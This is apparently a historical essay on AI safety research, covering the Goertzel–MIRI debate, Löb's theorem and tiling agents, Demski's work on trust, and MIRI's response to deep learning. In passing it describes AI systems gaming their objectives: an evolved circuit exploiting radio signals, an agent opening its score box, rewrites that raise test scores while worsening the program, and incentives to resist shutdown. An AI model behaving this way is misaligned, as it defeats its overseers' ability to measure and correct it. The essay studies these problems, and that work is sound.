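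Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source AI project called OpenCog, knew the institute from the inside. It had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and for a while he held the title of Director of Research. When Goertzel wrote about OpenCog on his blog in 2010, so many readers told him it might kill everyone that he wrote a reply. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four premises:

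1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for ours.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless that process starts from a provably friendly design, it will probably end badly.

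Goertzel found the first premise fairly plausible but irrelevant. *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes a later exchange with Muehlhauser in which Goertzel remarked that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He thought human values were robust, because they had already changed a great deal and existed in many forms. He thought an AI could improve itself rapidly, but only after it had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no firm opinion on the fourth premise and wanted to wait for experiments.

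He also doubted that a proof was feasible. Physicists might revise the laws it relied on, and nobody knew how to turn "friendly" into a precise goal, because people understand their values largely through empathy and experience. He thought people could best pass those values on to an AI by interacting with it. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power. He suspected that any very intelligent system built with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' assistants before there was a proof, study how they behaved, develop a theory from the results, and only then decide whether to go further.

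Critics from the institute's circle answered that Goertzel had misread the second premise. They worried less that roughly human values would drift than that programmers would never manage to install them. Yudkowsky said the aim had always been to avoid a separate chance of disaster at every rewrite, not to get a perfect guarantee. Both corrections are reasonable, but neither shows that Goertzel's toddlers would be dangerous. That claim depended on the third premise, about how fast AI would improve, and nobody had good evidence on it. People can learn from early systems and fix their mistakes if progress is gradual, but they might not get the chance if a toddler can become a superintelligence before anyone notices.

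Goertzel thought advanced AI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies, so delaying it on speculative grounds would also lead to deaths. Still, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and Muehlhauser began from the shared view that humanity was on a risky course in any case.

### Does readable code make a readable mind?

The case against opaque systems implies that a more readable one would be safer. Minsky had already warned that rules interact in unexpected ways as they multiply. The clinic's file guard shows how this can happen with only five:

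1. Every file in the medical folder is private.
2. The program refuses anyone who asks for a private file they don't own.
3. Whoever creates a file owns it.
4. Any member of staff may restore a file from the backup.
5. Restoring a file creates a new copy in the same folder.

Every rule is sensible, and anyone can read them all in half a minute. Suppose Bob, who cleans the clinic and has a staff account, restores the scan from the backup. That creates a new copy, so Bob owns it, and the program opens it for him. The program still meets its formal specification, which required only that it never open a medical file for someone who doesn't own it.

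A careful reader could find this flaw, but real rule bases are much larger. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts each customer's computer needed. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year, and its maintainers reported that it was getting harder to modify. That many rules form about 19 million pairs and 40 billion groups of three. Someone checking one group per second without a break would need seven months for the pairs and about 1,260 years for the groups of three. Even those checks could miss a flaw like the one in Bob's trick, which depends on all five of the clinic's rules.

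Computers can check much faster, but mathematics also limits what they can check. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied rules for granting and passing on access to files. They proved that no general procedure can decide, for every such set of rules, whether someone could eventually get access they shouldn't have. They also found that the question becomes decidable if each command makes only one elementary change. This supports Yudkowsky's reply about Rice's theorem, that engineers can choose designs they can analyze. But the restriction limits what the rules can express, and nobody knew whether a mind could work under a similar restriction.

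Readable rules can also seem to contain more understanding than they do. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed the parts did what the names described. He suggested using a meaningless label like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still tell what the part did. In the clinic's rules, the term "private" only determines which requests the program refuses. If we rename it, the program works exactly as before, but the rules seem much less clear to a human reader.

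The rules do have an advantage after something goes wrong. The program can print the steps that led it to open the scan, and an administrator can see that the third rule needs an exception for restored files. Pomerleau, by contrast, had to investigate his network almost as if it were a laboratory animal. But being able to trace a mistake helps most when people can recover from it and try again.

The rules' exact definitions are also useful to a theorem prover. Given a better specification, such as one that allows only the patient and the patient's doctors to ever see the contents of a medical file or any copy of it, a prover could find Bob's trick almost instantly, but someone would first have to think of mentioning copies.

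## Löb's theorem and the attempt to build self-trusting agents, 2012 to 2016

Even a perfect specification would not let the clinic's program approve a better version of its own theorem prover. Suppose the specification covers copies, backups and everything else that matters, and the program acts only after proving that an action meets it. Somebody then offers it a faster prover with the same axioms and rules. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that rules out the obvious argument for accepting the new prover, which is that the program already relies on the same axioms.

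Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", a 2013 paper for MIRI. A tiling agent approves successors that reason and choose as it does, and they do the same in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that trust in this setting means being able to prove that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. The Löbian obstacle blocks the simplest agent of this kind.

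### From a proof to the thing proved

Let *T* be the theory the agent reasons in, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, and let *G* be its goal. The notation □φ means that *T* proves φ. The agent takes an action *b* only when it has a proof in *T* that *b* achieves *G*.

Before handing control to a successor, the agent must prove that the successor's actions will achieve *G* too. It can read the successor's code and see that the successor also acts only on proofs in *T*. This lets it establish:

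For every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then □(*b* achieves *G*).

But what it needs is:

For every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* achieves *G*.

The only difference is the □. To remove it, *T* must prove □φ → φ for every φ of the form "*b* achieves *G*".

If the successor had already proved that a certain patient may see the scan, the old program could check each step of the proof and reach the same conclusion. The difficulty is approving proofs it hasn't seen. It can't solve this by predicting each of the successor's decisions, because a successor that predictable would hardly be more intelligent than the old program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the agent to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses. They called this requirement the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

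A person would drop the □ without noticing. The axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so whatever they prove is true, but *T* cannot prove this about itself.

### Why a theory that trusts itself can prove anything

Löb's theorem applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

So *T* can vouch in advance for a proof of φ only if it can already prove φ. The derivation uses three facts about provability:

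- If *T* proves φ, it also proves □φ, because it can check the finished proof.
- *T* proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- *T* proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside *T*.

The proof also uses Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences. For any φ, this gives a sentence *L* that *T* can prove equivalent to □*L* → φ. So *L* amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ". Now assume that *T* proves □φ → φ.

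| Line | *T* proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *L* → (□*L* → φ) | The way *L* is built |
| 2 | □(*L* → (□*L* → φ)) | *T* has proved line 1 |
| 3 | □*L* → □(□*L* → φ) | Second fact, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □*L* → (□□*L* → □φ) | Second fact, applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □*L* → □□*L* | Third fact |
| 6 | □*L* → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 8 | □*L* → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | *L* | Line 8 is equivalent to *L* |
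| 10 | □*L* | *T* has proved line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The argument works for any sentence φ. A theory with general self-trust would have line 7 for every φ, including "0 = 1" and "Bob may read every file in the clinic", and would therefore prove all of them. An agent using this theory could find, for any action, a valid proof that the action would achieve its goal.

Gödel's result that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that *T* doesn't prove 0 = 1, and a theory that proved this would also prove 0 = 1.

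*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In these logics, □φ means that the agent knows or believes φ. The logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the same assumption as line 7. The usual logic of belief assumes only that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction, but that is the "0 = 1" case. Both kinds of logic become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences like *L* about itself. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this.

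Designers can easily run into the theorem by accident. For example, they might call an action "acceptable" if it is safe or if *T* proves that it is acceptable, expecting any chain of such proofs to end in a proof of safety. By this definition, if *T* proves an action acceptable then it is acceptable, so by Löb's theorem *T* proves that every action is acceptable, and the clinic's program would open any file for anyone.

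### Chains of theories

A theory trusts another if, for every statement φ, it proves that φ is true whenever the other theory proves φ. No consistent theory can trust itself, but a stronger theory can trust a weaker one. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ add axioms that express trust in *T*₀, let *T*₂ do the same for *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons with *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₈. The tenth successor uses *T*₀, and the sequence has no weaker theory for its own successor to use.

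The limit on generations is not very serious by itself. Designers could start at level one billion, which takes hardly any more work to write down and would cover even the billions of rewrites Fallenstein had mentioned. They could also start with an agent at an infinite level, which trusts all the finite levels, but it would have to give its successor a specific finite level, and the countdown would begin from there.

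A worse problem is that every successor reasons in a weaker theory than its parent. Logicians illustrate the difference with a game against a hydra, a tree-shaped monster that can grow many new heads whenever the player cuts one off. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads they choose. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. *T*₁ can, because it includes the principle that whatever ordinary arithmetic proves is true. A parent using *T*₁ could therefore prove that every hydra dies, while its successor, using ordinary arithmetic, could not, even though the process is supposed to produce greater intelligence.

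*T*₀ could instead trust *T*₁, *T*₁ trust *T*₂, and so on forever, so that no successor would be weaker. But raising every index by one turns any proof in *T*₀ into a proof in *T*₁. *T*₀ can prove that this always works, so trusting *T*₁ means trusting itself, and every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper repairs the tower by making the trust conditional. *T*ₙ trusts *T*ₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. The agent can check this for any particular *n* by decoding the number. But it can't prove the condition for every *n*, because that would prove ZF consistent, so it can no longer shift all its proofs upward. Each agent can now approve the next, and no agent's theory is weaker than ordinary arithmetic.

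The drawback is that *T*₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. It can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every *n*, so it proves that some *n* breaks the condition and hence that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that relied on *T*₀ could do real harm. If it were told to wait while a computer searched for a contradiction in ZF, it would prove that the search must end, and might wait forever.

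In 2013 Yudkowsky showed that unlimited trust in successors can also lead to endless delay, a problem he called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the clinic's program must delete an expired file, and any day will do. Today's version can infer that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the file gets deleted. If it can trust such proofs, it can conclude that leaving the job until tomorrow is safe. Every later version can reason the same way, so the file never gets deleted.

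### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein found a more attractive escape, called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses exactly the same theory. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) for a whole number that the theory says almost nothing about, and one new family of axioms:

If κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The theory includes the new axioms, so its statements about proofs refer to its own proofs. The axioms allow a statement to be inferred from the fact that it has a proof, but each such inference uses up one step.

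As a simplified example, suppose each version of the clinic's program must prove that no file will leak for κ generations, counting its own. The successor will act only on such a proof. If κ is more than 0, the parent can conclude from this and the new axiom that no file will leak for κ − 1 generations starting with the successor. The parent can check its own generation directly, which makes κ generations in all. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So the parent can approve a successor just like itself without determining κ.

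The theory can be shown to be consistent by first reading κ as 0. The new axioms are then true, because they apply only when κ is greater than 0. The other axioms are true as well, so everything the theory proves is true on this reading. This means that whenever the theory proves φ(κ), φ(0) is true. The new axioms require exactly this when κ is 1, so the theory is also true when κ is 1. By the same reasoning, it is true when κ is 2, 3 or any other whole number. People outside the system can therefore choose κ as large as they like without causing a contradiction.

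It is hard to say what κ means to the agent, since it isn't the number of generations that will really exist and no observation could reveal it. The method also works better for prohibiting actions than for achieving goals. If the program must delete the expired file within κ days, it can't leave the job until tomorrow, because κ might be 0. This prevents procrastination, but for the same reason the program could never prove that a plan that takes two days would succeed.

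In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, implemented a related technique, model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL4. HOL4 helps people construct formal proofs and checks them with a small core like that of Milner's LCF. Fallenstein and Kumar described HOL's formulas and proofs as data inside HOL itself, and built a mathematical model in which each of these inner formulas is either true or false. HOL's rules are sound, so anything the inner system proves is true in the model.

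Fallenstein and Kumar still had to show that "φ is true in the model" means the same as φ. If φ is about lists of numbers, for instance, the model's lists have to match the real ones. They wrote a procedure that constructs a formal proof of this match for a given φ. With that proof, HOL4 could infer φ from "φ is provable".

Löb's theorem allows this because only the outer system assumes the existence of a "large cardinal", a set so big that HOL alone can't prove it exists. One such assumption justifies one act of trust. For repeated self-replacement, the researchers assumed an infinite hierarchy of these sets and used a variable for the position in it, much like κ. This was an advance on pencil-and-paper logic, but it provided only one of the tools a self-modifying AI would need, since the software did not invent rewrites or decide whether they were useful.

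### Trust in probabilities

Perhaps an agent could be almost certain of its own reliability instead of proving it. In 2013 Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, worked on this with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They studied a function P that gives a probability to every sentence in a language, including sentences about P itself, and proved that some coherent choice of P satisfies a reflection principle:

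If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement "*a* < P(φ) < *b*".

The principle holds even for the self-referential sentences that cause contradictions in logic. Let *S* be the sentence "P(*S*) is less than 0.5". If P(*S*) were 0.6, P would assign probability 1 to the claim that P(*S*) is above 0.5. That claim implies that *S* is false, so P(*S*) would have to be 0. If P(*S*) were 0.4, P would assign probability 1 to the claim that P(*S*) is below 0.5, which is *S* itself, so P(*S*) would have to be 1. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. P can then assign probability 1 to the claim that P(*S*) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not to any claim about which side of 0.5 it falls on, and this small uncertainty is enough to prevent the contradiction.

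However, the proof showed only that such a function exists. It gave no way to compute the function, or for an agent to use it to choose actions or approve successors. Later chapters of the tiling paper discussed probabilistic agents and agents with limited computing power, but left both problems open.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on the statements, and it sets the prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the prices of provable statements approach 1. The algorithm also develops a kind of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on its later assigning a statement a high probability, it already assigns that statement a high probability. Logical induction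 offers a theory of how a system could learn to trust itself, but it can't certify the system's next rewrite of itself, because it is far too slow to use and doesn't guarantee when its estimates will become good.

### Weaker kinds of trust and shorter proofs

Soon after the tiling paper appeared, the mathematician Nik Weaver offered a different solution in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Weaver added a predicate for "assertible", which roughly means that there are good grounds to assert a sentence, and did not assume that every sentence either is assertible or isn't. Such a system can verify that its own theorems are assertible, but designers would have to rely on assertibility instead of truth when deciding what an agent may do.

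Weaver noted that approving a single action is easier than giving another agent general permission to act, because general permission covers every judgment that agent might make. For a self-modifying machine, his approach could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

A restriction like this is appealing in practice because designers could freeze the proof checker and let the AI rewrite only the part that suggests actions. Since the frozen checker would examine every action, the designers could decide to trust it, and the AI wouldn't have to. But the AI could never improve its checker, and it would face the Löbian obstacle again if it tried to build a separate machine whose actions the checker wouldn't examine.

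Real computers can write only short proofs, but limiting the length of proofs doesn't help much. In 2016 Andrew Critch, a mathematician at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem that has such a limit. Suppose *T* proves, for every large number *k*, that φ(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols. Roughly speaking, if *f*(*k*) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of *k*, then *T* proves φ(*k*) for every large *k*.

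Critch was also interested in using Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from approving its successor, to show that two agents can cooperate if they can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each gain by betraying the other but do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player is a program that reads the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. So "both cooperate" follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem it is provable, so both programs cooperate. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues had published a version of this argument in 2014, and Critch extended it to programs with limited resources.

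### Was this the right problem to study?

In 2013 the tiling paper set off a long online argument about whether the research was relevant to real AI. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, thought there might be something like 10 billion equally plausible models of how a powerful AI could work, so the chance that MIRI had picked a relevant one was tiny. He asked why a self-improving AI should resemble Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's logical agent more than the Chinese economy, which also improves itself, or a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions.

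Sinick's best guess was that the first general AI would have many interacting specialized parts, as he thought a human mind does, and no mathematically defined utility function. He agreed that its values might be bad or might drift, but thought keeping them stable would require quite different methods. He expected AI to develop as bridge building had, with experiments narrowing down an enormous number of possible designs. Once bridge builders found that a material was too weak, for instance, they could ignore every design that used it. He thought safety research would be much easier once people could see what kind of AI they were dealing with.

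Yudkowsky replied that the argument about 10 billion models would also imply that nobody could have made any progress in AI during the previous sixty years, since every program is different. Useful ideas carry over from one design to another. He also didn't claim that real AIs would be logical. The paper included the caveat that new evidence can overturn a judgment of probability, but not a proof. An agent that relies on probabilities therefore couldn't simply adopt the paper's design.

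He thought the formal model was valuable because it made such failures easy to state. People who could previously only worry vaguely about stable self-modification could now name a property the model lacked and try to supply it. He compared it with AIXI, a model of an ideal agent, which had helped him explain precisely what he thought was wrong with AIXI itself. He said he would also be interested in an equally precise paper about an economy that built another economy while preserving its basic prices.

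Jacob Steinhardt, whose suggestion about martingales came from the same discussion, found MIRI's general picture of AI mostly reasonable. But he thought it separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, since any program that learns is already modifying itself. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its changes safe, or would be able to, and he thought the use of logic obscured the real issues. He thought anyone building advanced AI would have to solve most of the problems MIRI was working on, so he expected mainstream research to solve them along the way. But he wasn't very confident of this and thought it reasonable for MIRI to pursue its own approach.

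Yudkowsky was right that people can learn from a precise failure, and the work on κ and on probabilistic reflection grew out of this one. But his reply didn't really answer Sinick's question about priorities, because a precise problem can be worth solving and still be the wrong one for a small institute that thinks it has little time. Steinhardt's objection was stronger because he gave a specific reason to expect the model to miss something, namely that an AI that changes with every example it sees doesn't stop to approve a successor.

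Hibbard raised a different objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). An agent that proves things about the world must first assume probabilities for what it might observe and for how reliable its memory is. These assumptions are arbitrary, so Hibbard concluded that the agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He made an exception for pure mathematics, which doesn't depend on observation. Most of MIRI's case relied on that exception, because MIRI aimed to prove things about code. But the tiling agent had to prove that *b* achieves *G*, and if *G* is about patients, Hibbard's objection applies.

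### Tiling without proofs

By late 2024, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, knew of nobody else from the original group who was still studying tiling. He had lost interest in the logical version. He thought that trying to prove every action safe was the wrong approach, and that results about probabilistic agents could be strong enough, with solutions that looked less suspicious.

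Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define trust as a preference. An agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify that self when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But removing the Löbian obstacle doesn't prove that agents tile, because an agent may have other reasons to change itself.

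For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. A policy of paying earns $45 on average, while refusing earns nothing. Yet an ordinary agent that has already seen heads will refuse, since paying would now only lose it money. Before the toss, the same agent would want to rewrite itself to pay, so its way of making decisions doesn't tile.

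Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent picks its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its reward depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another in which the agent acts as if it had made the change but does not make it. Both policies earn the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

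Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because it breaks the Vingean principle. The agent works out every future decision in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust anybody. A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice and can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it pressed red the first time, then red is worth $4.50 on average and green only $1. So it presses red, though it would have reason to rewrite itself to always press green.

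They can prove that the second agent also tiles if they assume that it never falls into traps like this. But they call that assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. They then replace it with narrower assumptions, one of which limits each self-modification to changing a single decision.

A later unsigned paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to remove another unrealistic requirement, that the agent know all the logical consequences of its beliefs. It shows that if the agent misjudges its future choices by a small amount ε, this can make self-modification look better by at most ε. If the agent learns well enough, the average error over time approaches zero.

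But the average number of mistakes per step can fall toward zero while the total keeps rising. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number. After a million steps, it has made a thousand mistakes, an average of one in a thousand, and the average keeps falling. If a mistake can lead to a rewrite that permanently damages the agent's goals, even the first one may be too many. This problem of repeated rewrites led Yudkowsky to ask for proofs.

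Demski has continued to make the assumptions more realistic. The 2025 theorems treat self-modification as a special type of action that always works as intended. According to the January 2026 *understanding trust project update*, a second paper, "Communication & Trust", gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own thinking. In *coherent care*, written while he was preparing the next theorem, Demski acknowledges a real drawback of updateless agents. Somebody has to supply their prior, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence, and it isn't clear what these should include, such as which mathematical truths an agent should know from the start.

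Abram Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. On his page for applicants to a research training program, he describes a model with two logical inductors, one standing for human scientific and philosophical progress and the other for AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. This is closer to people's actual situation, since they will have to decide whether to rely on AI systems whose reasoning they can't fully follow.

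The old question has become practical now that agents rewrite their own code. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof builds a program that runs the gate on its own code, then gives a useless answer if the gate accepts it and a good one if the gate rejects it. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. They also provide versions of their main theorems for Lean, a widely used proof checker.

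The result allows a safe gate, but any such gate must miss some improvements. A gate can also be exactly right about a limited test if it runs every candidate on a finite list of inputs for a fixed time. But a series of rewrites can then raise the test score at every step while making the program worse. Suppose the clinic tests its program only on requests made in January, and each rewrite corrects one January error but introduces two errors later in the year. After 50 rewrites, the program gets 50 more January requests right but 50 fewer requests right over the whole year. A gate that required a proof about the whole year would have stopped the first of these rewrites but, like a Gödel machine, would also have rejected good rewrites that have no proof.

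## How deep learning changed the research plan, 2012 to 2022

The research on tiling agents assumed an AI with a readable program and an explicit goal, but during the same years the most capable AI systems stopped having either.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, it missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Most rivals relied on visual features that researchers had designed by hand. AlexNet's three creators, at the University of Toronto, chose its layers and training procedure, but backpropagation set its weights from 1.2 million labeled photographs, so nobody designed what it learned. The same was true of the neural networks that took over speech recognition and much of machine translation in the next few years.

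### Could a safe machine contain an opaque part?

MIRI did not insist that every part of an AI be transparent. In an October 2013 conversation that MIRI published, Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether Yudkowsky would put a hypothetical Google vision system in a Friendly AI. The system would work as well as the human visual cortex but would have learned everything statistically, much as a neural network does.

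Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy with an opaque system if its learning algorithm was well understood and it only formed beliefs. He was more worried about opaque parts that chose actions, especially those that chose changes to the AI itself, because "reality bites back" against false beliefs. If a clinic's AI misreads the name on a scan, some of its predictions will fail, and the parts that still work correctly can detect the error. But if a tenth of its goals change, no observation will give the unchanged parts evidence of a problem.

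He also wanted the AI to reason about the outside world with probabilities rather than describe it in formal logic, which he thought fitted transistors much better than the environment. The proofs would be about the AI's reasoning. For example, the AI might prove that a rewrite would be expected to improve its reasoning without adding a new, independent chance of disaster.

Steinhardt asked why statistical guarantees wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky trusted them for repeated draws from the same barrel, where after a thousand good draws the next has less than a one in a thousand chance of being bad. But he argued that a superintelligence's first decision would not come from the barrel its designers had tested. Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work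 to be safe, but he saw no reason why every AI that worked would be safe.

The compromise over opaque parts was sensible as long as neural networks were used only for vision. Yudkowsky thought a design that began with safety could include opaque parts, but he was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a finished system made of them. Muehlhauser thought that some "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms was probably the quickest route to general AI, which would mean MIRI was asking developers to take a slower one.

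### The defense of theory

MIRI defended its research in the summer of 2015 with *MIRI's Approach*, an essay by its new executive director, Nate Soares. Soares assumed that the first superintelligence would be new software and not a brain emulation, but he didn't assume what kind. He noted that researchers were already improving deep networks without a theory of why they worked so well. He thought trial and error was fine for ordinary applications, but wanted much more confidence than it gave before anyone switched on a superintelligence.

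His example of the danger was a circuit from 2002. The researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, which produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of building an oscillator in the usual way. Extensive tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this if the simulation left out radio waves.

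To find useful theory before anyone knew what the AI would look like, Soares asked what people would still be unable to do if the problem were far easier. Imagine a computer the size of Jupiter with a simple goal, to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get high scores from an indestructible box, the program would be easy to describe:

1. Treat every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works.
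2. Discard the hypotheses that conflict with what the box has done so far.
3. Give simpler hypotheses more weight.
4. Choose the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest.

The box must be indestructible because otherwise the best plan might be to open it and change the score. This method doesn't work for diamonds because each hypothesis only predicts observations, with nothing labeled as a carbon atom to count. The AI would need a world model it could inspect. It would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, however large the computer.

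Soares didn't expect anyone to run the resulting theory directly. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. No computer could do that, but the concepts of game trees and search helped people build Deep Blue. Soares hoped that MIRI's theory would be useful in the same way, whatever the architecture of the first general AI.

Jacob Cannell, who had just argued that the brain is a universal learning machine, replied in the comments that this was the wrong model of progress. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, a field full of approximations that people judge by trying them. He suggested raising a population of childlike AIs, testing their altruism, and letting the safest designs spread as they grew more intelligent. He added that if the brain was already efficient, successful AI would probably resemble it,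 so a general theory of Friendly AI would also have to cover artificial brains.

Soares answered that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their own complicated rules. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later found a cleaner way to handle uncertainty with probabilistic graphs. Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI models the world. He expected a clear explanation of the algorithm, and wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say they didn't know either, because it was just a big neural net they had trained for a long time.

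By 2022, a programmer would have said more or less the same. Cannell was also more accurate about the history. He pointed out that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, and that neural networks were now replacing them nearly everywhere, with Go programs among the remaining exceptions.

The essay makes a good case that building a powerful system without understanding it is dangerous. It makes a weaker case that a theory developed first will apply to whatever system people build. Shannon's ideas helped with Deep Blue because its programmers chose to write a search program. A trained network may have no part that corresponds to the theorist's concepts, as Cannell implied in asking about artificial brains.

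### AlphaGo and a second agenda

Go stopped being an exception in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Go has far too many continuations to search the way Deep Blue searched chess. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and an ordinary search program used both to look ahead. Minsky had recommended this kind of mixture, but in AlphaGo the judgment about moves and positions came from the networks.

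In an online exchange that year, one participant wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. They also concluded that AI progress was more incremental than they had thought, and that a sudden breakthrough in somebody's garage was probably not the main danger. Wei Dai replied that MIRI had always been at a disadvantage, because it had fewer resources than its competitors and had to choose a design it could predictably make friendly. He said this was why he had opposed MIRI doing AI research at all.

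In October 2017, Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and surpassed the version that beat Lee after three days of playing itself. He took this as evidence for his side of the old debate with Hanson, because a fairly simple system had improved by discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson answered that simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as linear regression, were nothing new and had never come close to adding up to general intelligence. Both had a point, since a board game has fixed rules and an unambiguous score. Soares later wrote that one reason not to fear AlphaGo was that it reasoned only about a Go board and not about the world.

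Two months after the match with Lee, MIRI (2016), citing the power and generality of deep learning, announced that half its research team would begin to study what would follow if techniques like the machine learning of the time produced general AI. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) added the assumption that general AI might come soon. The other half of the team continued with the 2014 agenda, which MIRI renamed "agent foundations".

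*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the new agenda in full. It had eight research areas, several of which concerned AIs that carry out limited tasks. An AI that learns what a burrito is from a hundred examples should make ordinary burritos, not microscopic ones that are cheaper to make and technically count as burritos. An AI that builds a house for a homeless family should not demolish the neighbors' houses for materials. An AI should also have no incentive to prevent people from shutting it down.

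Another area, ambiguity detection, responded directly to the problem of Yudkowsky's tanks. At the clinic, "refuse strangers" and "refuse people at night" fitted the training data equally well. Suppose the program keeps every rule that fits and asks an administrator whenever the rules disagree. When a stranger requests a file at noon, the two rules disagree, so the program asks. The answer "refuse" eliminates the rule about night. If the program starts with *N* rules and one of them is right, every question eliminates at least one wrong rule, so the program needs at most *N* − 1 questions.

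This guarantee doesn't depend on the future resembling the past. But a large network could represent an enormous number of rules, and the right one might not be among them. MIRI acknowledged that researchers still needed realistic limits on the number of errors and questions.

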